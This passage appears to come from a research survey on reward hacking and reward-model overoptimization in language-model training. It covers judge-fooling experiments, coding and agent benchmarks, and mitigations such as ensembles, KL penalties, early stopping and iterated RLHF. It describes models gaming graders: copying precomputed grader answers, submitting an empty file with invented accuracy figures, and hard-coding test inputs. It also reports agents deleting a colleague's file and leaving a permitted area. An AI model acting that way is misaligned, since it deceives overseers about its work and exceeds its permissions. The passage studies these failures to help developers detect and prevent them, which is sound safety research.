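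The training logs could also be misleading, because the accuracy of sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, which looks like learning. Wang checked four of these combinations at step 50 by comparing random samples on held-out problems with the policy's most probable answers. For the larger policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of random samples rose by 23 points. The accuracy of the most probable answers, which is what the table shows, rose by only 3.5 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. The policy had learned little mathematics. Training had mostly made its random samples more like the answers it already gave the highest probability, which is still useful to anyone who samples at random.

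### When the reward is the correct answer

To test whether accuracy had stayed flat because the training recipe was too short or the policies too small, Wang repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 9.6. The recipe could therefore improve this policy's accuracy, and the judges' errors probably explain why it hadn't before.

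The smaller policy gained 2.2 points with a perfect grader, with a range from −1.5 to 5.9, which is not a detectable improvement in that time. Its flat accuracy under the strongest judge is therefore not evidence against that judge. Its steep falls under weak judges are evidence against those judges, because at step 150 it still solved 32% of the held-out problems with correct rewards but 2% under the weakest OLMo judge.

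The control had only two runs per policy, and a program graded the answers by extracting the final number. In a check of 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong, the program had misread about 6%, which is too few to explain the main result.

### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

In these experiments, the more capable policy didn't consistently exploit the same judge more. It fooled the two judges with 3 billion parameters somewhat later than the smaller policy did. Against the largest Qwen judge, the two policies reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at about the same time, but the larger policy reached 0.5 in about 90 steps and the smaller one in an estimated 192. The 0.5 threshold is just above the level where this judge's fooled fraction usually settled, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it. The earlier crossing is therefore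 weak evidence that the larger policy was better at fooling the judge.

The choice of judge mattered much more. Wang measured each judge's initial quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, where −1 would mean that better judges always ended up less fooled. The 95% range is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and should probably be wider because the combinations share judges and policies.

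Larger judges did better within each family, but not across families. The Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the smaller policy. AUC is not a safe way to choose a judge either. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit, so Wang limits his finding to judges without special training. He also looked for a better predictor among measurements made before training, but the one he chose did no better than AUC on three held-out judges, which are too few for a firm conclusion.

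A competing view is that the speed of judge hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. Wang attributes it to Kenton and colleagues (2026), who study debate as a way to help a weaker judge. To test it, he defined the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of only 1.49, because the policy is so much better. The smaller policy exploited its judge after about 26 steps and the larger policy after about 90. If the gap determined the timing, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. In a second pair, which Wang had also chosen before running the relevant experiments, exploitation again came sooner with the larger gap, after 19 steps instead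 of 37.

Two pairs can count against a simple version of the gap view, but they can't establish that only the judge matters. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus one of two constants. The two explanations therefore predict similar results for most combinations, and 12 combinations were too few to separate them statistically. Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy in a creative-writing task. They found that the reward model's size mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy. That fits the view that the judge's quality is decisive.

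Neither study provides much evidence about policies far more capable than their judges. Wang tried one judge smaller than the policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, almost as many as the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it had also fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge almost completely, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse. Kenton and colleagues trained against a judge weaker than the policy and found that weakening it further made hacking faster. However, they changed the judge, and testing the extrapolation would require keeping the judge fixed while making the policy much stronger.

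This is mildly encouraging for the updated-grader claim. Developers who switch to a better judge can expect it to accept fewer of the policy's wrong answers, at least within this range. But on problems written for schoolchildren, even the best judge Wang tried went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to accepting about half.

### Stronger coding agents and hidden tests

Tests of released models cover a much wider range of ability, although they answer a somewhat different question. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and these check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible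 tests might join two tables or group the results, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The researchers measure

reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two, though even the strongest had some gap. Leike and colleagues allowed for this favourable possibility, in which a more capable system more often does the task as intended and the grader's weaknesses matter less.

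Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but part of it may come from models that tried to write a working program and failed. A model that builds each feature in good faith but can't make them work together would also have a large gap. Only some cases are clearly deliberate, such as a "compiler" whose 2,900 lines were mostly a lookup table of the test inputs. The trend across models may therefore reflect only differences in programming ability. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the visible tests, since the score overstates the program's quality either way.

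The advantage of stronger models may also disappear if developers give them larger tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the gap between visible and hidden test scores in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points. The worst gaps were around 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on those above 25,000, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks also produced large gaps. Further attempts to improve a program didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened late in the search.

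### Two models with the same origin

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked for exploits directly. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts that an agent could find in ordinary work, and checked the logs of every run against fixed rules. In one task, models had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, which took two actions instead of about eight. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions and found that the program never opened the trained model. R1-Zero then wrote down plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

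The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and the same pretraining. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% range 0.1% to 2.6%), while R1-Zero, which learned from coded rewards, did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference appeared in all four task families. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining, including but not limited to reinforcement learning.

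Ability seems to explain much less. V3 completed 78% of the tasks and R1-Zero 81%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The rise for Opus alone could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A model that behaves well on tasks that are easy for it may therefore behave worse on work near the limit of its ability, which is the work developers most want from stronger models.

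When Thaman protected the tests better by restricting access to files and verifying each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of success. Such measures can't correct the errors of a learned reward model.

### Gray Swan's tracker

More recent models differ even more widely. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, began publishing regular results from 17 benchmarks. It also tests models privately for AI companies, but says it pays for the public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and defines the reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

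According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% (Gray Swan's press release gives the lowest rate as 0.7%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) had the highest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so models from one company can differ almost as much as models from different companies. These figures don't suggest that cheating must increase as models improve.

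The lowest rates are based on very few instances of cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a scenario has only five runs, cheating in one of them adds 0.8 points to the average, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's entire rate. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but the order of the best models could easily change if the test were repeated.

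Some of the scenarios also have little to do with errors in a grader. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for individual scenarios from Gray Swan's benchmark. In an exercise that required breaking into a computer system, Beam left the permitted area in none of five runs when it could succeed within it, but in four of five when it could succeed only by leaving. An average over scenarios therefore depends heavily on how many of them have an honest solution.

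### Why the rates don't form one scale

Plotting all these rates on one graph against the models' ability would be meaningless, because companies' rankings can change from one benchmark to another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) contains machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as test data that overlap with the training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate there and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, whereas in Gray Swan's tests Anthropic's models were among the best and Moonshot's among the worst. The model versions differ, so both results may be right, but neither gives a general ranking of companies.

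| Benchmark | What counts as cheating | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Logs match a rule for one of six kinds of exploit | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Gray Swan | The agent cheated to complete an ordinary task | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| *BAITBENCH* | Judges class the final solution as reward hacking | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

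The instructions also affect how often agents hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), telling agents not to hack lowered the rate without eliminating it, and for most models it fell further as the instructions revealed more about the planted weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate stayed far higher than the others' throughout. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced cheating by only about 6 points, from a base above 50%. A difference between two benchmarks may therefore come from how their prompts are worded.

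Even a perfectly consistent benchmark of this kind would measure a model's tendency to cheat after its developer had tried to train that tendency away. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully so that reinforcement learning doesn't lead models to unintended solutions. A low cheating rate may mean that a company did this well, but it doesn't show how accurate the company's reward models were, or whether they would stay accurate if a stronger policy trained against them. The models in these benchmarks hadn't seen most of the tests before, and the weaknesses were mainly in files, code and permissions. Wang's small policies are better evidence about learned graders because they trained against the judges whose errors he measured.

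A low measured cheating rate can also mean that a model cheats in ways the benchmark misses. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs, but the benchmark detects 80% of the first model's cheating and only 20% of the second's. Their measured rates are then 8% and 2%, so the second model appears to cheat a quarter as often as the first. This error could be larger for stronger models, since they may find subtler exploits.

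The evaluation organization METR noticed cheating partly because agents that exploited bugs in the scoring code got "impossibly high scores" (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). An agent that aimed for a merely good score would have attracted less attention. The Mythos model that deliberately submitted a worse solution appears to have aimed for such a score.

Thaman therefore treats his rates as lower bounds. He checked 50 runs that his rules hadn't flagged and found no exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still contain one. Eight of his 13 models had measured rates below 5%, including two at zero, so for these models undetected exploits could be more common than the ones he found.

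## Trials of ensembles, penalties and early stopping

Developers can't count on detecting every exploit after training, so they also try to make the policy less likely to learn one. The cheapest remedies use the same human comparisons but make the optimization more conservative. Developers can score the policy with several reward models at once, penalize it for moving far from its starting point, or stop training early.

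### How an ensemble combines scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

mean rule: reward = average score

minimum rule: reward = lowest score

variance rule: reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

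The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The developer chooses the weight λ. The table shows the rules applied to invented scores from five reward models, with λ set to 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 5.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
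| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

When only one of the five models badly overrates an answer, the mean scores that answer above the good one, but the other two rules score it well below. All three rules rank the overrated answer first when all five models overrate it. The variance penalty then subtracts only 0.01 points from each answer, because the models agree equally closely on both.

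### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used public models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and their policy had 1.4 billion. Most of their ensembles had five proxies with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

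The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With exact labels, none of the three rules for combining the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the advantage grew to about 75%. The mean rule did lead to overoptimization in that case, but the other two did not.

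In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it on their own. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, without notably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels and a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards answers that only some of the models overrated.

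This is good evidence that ensembles protect against errors that differ between reward models. But the experiment suits ensembles particularly well because its label noise was random. If real annotators shared a bias, all five models would learn it. Coste and colleagues' conclusion that the cautious rules "practically" eliminate overoptimization is therefore too strong to apply to human preferences.

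### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human comparisons and found more overoptimization. They asked whether reward models make more varied errors if they also differ in pretraining, the stage where a model learns from general text. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

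Comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model might score every answer to some prompt three points higher than the others do. Its scores would then have no effect under the minimum rule. To put the models on a common scale, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. In one test with best-of-n summaries, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90%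 for one with varied pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores often fell when a single reward model supplied the reward. When an ensemble of reward models with varied pretraining supplied it, the scores fell only if the ensemble used the smallest reward models. Evaluation by a separate language model, not trained on the comparisons, showed more overoptimization than the larger model's scores did.

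Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the policies' answers that even varied pretraining didn't prevent. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the post. When rewarded for factual accuracy, policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which made the summaries harder to contradict but less informative. People didn't rate these answers, so some of the lists may have been real improvements. But the answers had moved far from anything in the comparisons, and every member of the ensemble gave them high scores.

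The researchers suggest an explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two answers are close in quality, but underestimate it for answers unlike the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves the policy towards those answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no way of combining the scores can solve this problem by itself. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. In the table above, the scores near 2 could belong to an excellent answer that all five models rated about right, or to a worthless one that they all overrated by two points. A developer needs information beyond the scores to tell which.

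Shared errors also limit how much an ensemble gains from extra members. If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, then

effective number of models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the actual number. Afrin and Shihab found that four of their models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula the correlation is about 0.56, so even a thousand such models would be worth only about 1.8. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors that all the models share.

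They also prove a bound on how much quality best-of-n loses by picking the highest-scoring answer instead of the best one. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average loss is at most

2 × √(2 × variance of the combined error × log n)

An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 models has two thirds of a single model's error variance, so log n can be 1.5 times as large before the bound gets worse. A developer who accepts the bound for best-of-100 sampling with one model could therefore use best-of-1,000 with the ensemble. This is useful, but it raises log n by only about 2.3 nats.

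### Ensembles of AI judges

Judges from different companies might share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on grade-school mathematics problems. The policy itself and three other models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the right answer. The reward was the average log probability the judges gave to "Yes".

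This rule is fairly cautious. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had assigned it 31%, whereas the ordinary mean would be 75%. Accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

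Rentschler and Roberts had more success with outside information. In a version where the policy was the only judge of its own answers, they put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the training problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed stable when they did it for 10% of the problems.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems. A very small policy wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The mean rule picked a right answer for 12 problems, the single judge that had looked best beforehand did so for 9, and no rule did so for more than 13. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The mean of all five judges beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% range 0.3 to 5.8). In this test, having several judges mattered more than the choice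 of rule, but every rule failed on most of the 44 problems that had a right answer available.

### Getting the benefit from one model

Running five reward models takes about five times the computing power and memory of running one. The overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share most of their weights. The members either share everything except the output layer or each have a small set of extra trainable weights (a technique called LoRA). One comparison found the LoRA version more effective against reward hacking. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since models that have less in common should make more varied errors.

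*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averages each weight across the copies to get a single reward model. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually fails, but it works here because the copies share their pretraining and their weights stay close enough that a blend of two copies is at least as accurate as the two are on average.

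In summarization, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the preference measure that the researchers treated as the truth. Averaging the weights also reduced the effect of wrong labels. Each copy memorizes wrong labels differently, so averaging weakens what they memorized and keeps what they all learned, but Ramé and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble keeps the memorized errors.

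Averaging more copies, up to ten, made the quality of the policy's summaries peak higher and collapse later, but it still collapsed. The method only works when the copies share pretraining, so it can't use differently pretrained models, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The averaged model gives just one score, so a developer can't use disagreement between the copies as a warning.

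Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single reward model. They split each score into many factors, none of which can be negative:

score = sum over factors of (strength in this answer × overall weight)

The reward model learns a probability distribution for each strength and each weight, instead of a single number. Training starts from the assumption that most of these values are near zero, so a factor has to help predict many comparisons before it gets much weight. This is meant to remove features that coincided with good answers only by chance in some of the data.

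The method does well on static tests. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model, 69.9% for an ensemble and 71.6% for InfoRM, the best competing method. On a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model.

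In a best-of-n test, Duan and colleagues found that the new reward model kept tracking a gold reward as KL rose, while an ordinary reward model didn't. The evidence from training is weaker because they trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO for only one pass over 20,000 prompts.

The first policy's average on eight benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 75.0, but 94% of this gain came from a reading test and a trivia test. The second policy gained only 0.2 points, less than it gained with four of the five rival methods. (These averages are recalculated from the benchmark scores because the printed averages for the untrained policies and the rivals are lower than those scores give.) Two experts who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the first policy 51% of the time and its untrained version 31% of the time. This shows that the training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would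 have done worse.

### KL penalties

The usual training objective already includes a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested its effect by training a policy with several penalty weights against the same reward model. The gold score depended only on how many nats the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty weight. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it affected the gold score like early stopping.

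At the same KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores without measurably higher gold scores, so the penalty slightly widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

A better reward model can change the relationship between reward and KL. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, policies optimized against ensembles with varied pretraining reached higher rewards at the same KL than policies optimized against single reward models. Ensembles and penalties are therefore complementary, which may be why Coste and colleagues needed only a small penalty when they used an ensemble.

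A KL penalty also partly restricts the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move many nats through changes unrelated to the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn very high scores without getting better, even within a tiny KL budget. A strong penalty can also leave a policy undertrained, because it discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

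### Finding the peak without the true reward

Developers have to decide how far the policy should move, whether they use a penalty or stop training early. The researchers in these experiments could see when performance peaked because they had a gold score or known answers. In ordinary training, developers see a proxy score that keeps rising past the peak.

The most direct solution is to have people rate the policy's answers at regular intervals. Suppose people prefer the policy's answers over the starting policy's in 65% of comparisons at one checkpoint and 60% at the next. They would have to make about 750 comparisons at each checkpoint for that fall to exceed two standard errors. Collecting that many is affordable for a chatbot's everyday answers but not for work that takes an expert a day to check. Optimization needn't stop exactly at the gold score's peak if the score is as flat near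 the peak as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n implies.

Checking for overoptimization with a second reward model is cheaper but may detect it too late. Bai and colleagues used this check with two reward models that shared the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this limits how much the models' errors could differ, so the check may have understated the overoptimization.

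Developers can also measure how much the models in an ensemble disagree, without any new labels. In Coste and colleagues' runs, disagreement rose sharply as the policy exploited individual models. A rise is a good reason to stop, but developers can't treat the lack of one as a reason to continue, because errors that all the models share don't cause disagreement.

### What stopping early gives up

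Stopping at the peak avoids the decline but gives up any further gains that training against an accurate grader would have achieved. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n gives a rough estimate of their size. In the earlier example, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gain never exceeded one standard deviation. With a better grader that had the same α but a β of zero, the gain would be two standard deviations at 4 nats and four at 16.

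In practice, the accuracy lost by stopping early can be small. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, a policy that judged its own answers went from about 30% accuracy to over 90% before the collapse, almost exactly matching a policy trained on the correct answers. Some of that rise may have come from learning to put the final answer in the required format. By contrast, Wang's policies, which trained on the same collection of problems against other AI judges, never made a detectable gain that stopping early could have preserved.

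These trials support a modest version of the limited-optimization claim. Developers who combine varied reward models, add a small KL penalty and check the results independently can often get a better policy and stop optimizing before it declines. More comparisons also raise the limit, but slowly. None of the trials gives a limit in nats that developers could rely on with a new policy and a new reward model. Each successful stop depended on some measure of true quality.

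Stopping early also limits progress more on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek trained for far longer on coded rewards than on learned preference rewards. If other developers do the same, their models will improve fastest at mathematics and programming, where coded tests allow long training, and more slowly at tasks such as judging a research plan, where the only graders are learned models.

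## Trials of updating and assisting the grader

Stopping training early leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected. A developer who wants to train for longer has to correct them. The remedies in this section update the grader during training or help it judge each answer.

### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Updating a reward model works as a loop:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
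2. Have labelers choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Train a new reward model on comparisons that include the new ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model for a while, then return to step 1.

Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF. Suppose the first reward model favours longer answers, and training against it has lengthened the policy's answers from about 200 words to 600 and filled them with repetition. In the second round, labelers compare answers of 450 and 600 words and mostly prefer the shorter ones, so the new reward model can learn where extra length stops helping.

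Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran this loop on a large scale in 2022, with updates about once a week. The trained policies wrote more good answers, so the new comparisons covered the higher-quality range, where the reward models had been less accurate. In each round they restarted the policy from the same supervised model instead of continuing with the previous round's policy. It is hard to tell from such a project how much overoptimization the updates prevented, because measuring this would require long comparison runs without updates.

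### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of updates. In a single round that moves the policy a distance d (the square root of its KL divergence), the gold score rises by d(α − β log d). Now divide the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives

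total gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain βd log k more than a single round. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36 standard deviations, at a distance of 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats). Four rounds covering the same distance would gain 3.24. Updating doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart, the loss from selecting for random noise in the scores.

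Developers who update the reward model can also train further. Each round can continue to its own peak, at a distance of exp(α/β − 1), where it gains β × exp(α/β − 1). The next round can then gain the same amount again, so the best achievable gain from k rounds is exactly k times the best gain from one. In the example, four rounds would gain 5.4 standard deviations and forty would gain 54.

The calculation does not support the updated-grader claim because it assumes the claim is true. Keeping α and β constant means that every new reward model is as accurate on its policy's answers as the first one was on the starting policy's.

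Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Aouad and colleagues' argument limits the gain at 7.4 nats to about 3.8 standard deviations if gold scores are normally distributed. With the coefficients above, the formula would predict a gain above this limit for seven rounds over that distance.

Several things could change α and β as the policy improves. If good answers are harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues found, α should fall. Suppose it falls by 0.2 per round in the example. Each round would then gain a third less than the one before. Four rounds would gain 3.3 standard deviations instead of 5.4, and the total could never exceed 4.1, however many rounds were run. Training also tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so each comparison may provide less information. β could jump if the policy learned to manipulate its grader.

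People may also make more mistakes as answers become harder to check. These mistakes wouldn't appear in α or β if the experimenter's gold score contained them too.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the loop with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of labelers. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

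| Decision in each round | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Which reward to optimize | The newest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the reward models, or a model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
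| Where to start the policy | The original supervised model, the last round's policy, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and fell below its starting level. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the supervised model stayed above that level, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so the improvement must have come from fresher data. Using all the comparisons helped further, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. Gao and colleagues found reward models close to useless below about 2,000 comparisons, so part of this extra benefit may come from having enough data.

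Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions became more alike, then diverged again as the policy moved further away.

The smaller gains in later rounds are consistent with the k-round formula. At a fixed distance, it predicts gains proportional to log k, which rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But the formula's more optimistic result, a maximum gain k times as large, requires each round to continue from the last round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, they got the worst results of all. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero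 in the third and fourth. Blending old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that a worse one has damaged. The damaged policy gives a narrow range of answers, so training has few better answers to reinforce. The experiment puts policies that continue training at a disadvantage, because the KL penalty was tiny and every round ran for its full length. If developers stopped each round near its peak, they would have a less damaged policy to continue with. Restarting is safer but discards the previous round's training, which takes little compute to repeat with 410 million parameters and a great deal with a large commercial model.

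### Attacking the reward model first

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to attack the reward model. It earns reward for answers that the target model scores above its average for ordinary answers but that a second reward model scores very low:

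attack reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

The weight λ was about 10, so the attacker mostly searched for answers to which the second model gave very low scores. The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They needed no human labels for these pairs. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

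The attacks revealed crude errors in three leading public reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, overrated answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attack had produced a worse answer with a higher score in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked.

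Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The procedure took three times the computing power. In the test with a gold model, the policy's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the improvement.

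Two AI judges and a reward model evaluated the trained policies, and one of the judges, Llama 405B, had trouble recognizing the attacks. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, though its test was stricter because it had to prefer the same answer in both orders. The 70-billion-parameter reward model is also based on Llama, so the two may share some errors. People did not judge the policies trained afterwards, so the evidence that the reward model resists this particular attack is stronger than the evidence that people would prefer the resulting policy.

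The method depends on disagreement between two reward models, so, like an ensemble, it can't find answers that both overrate. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement is informative only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

### An auditor for the reward model

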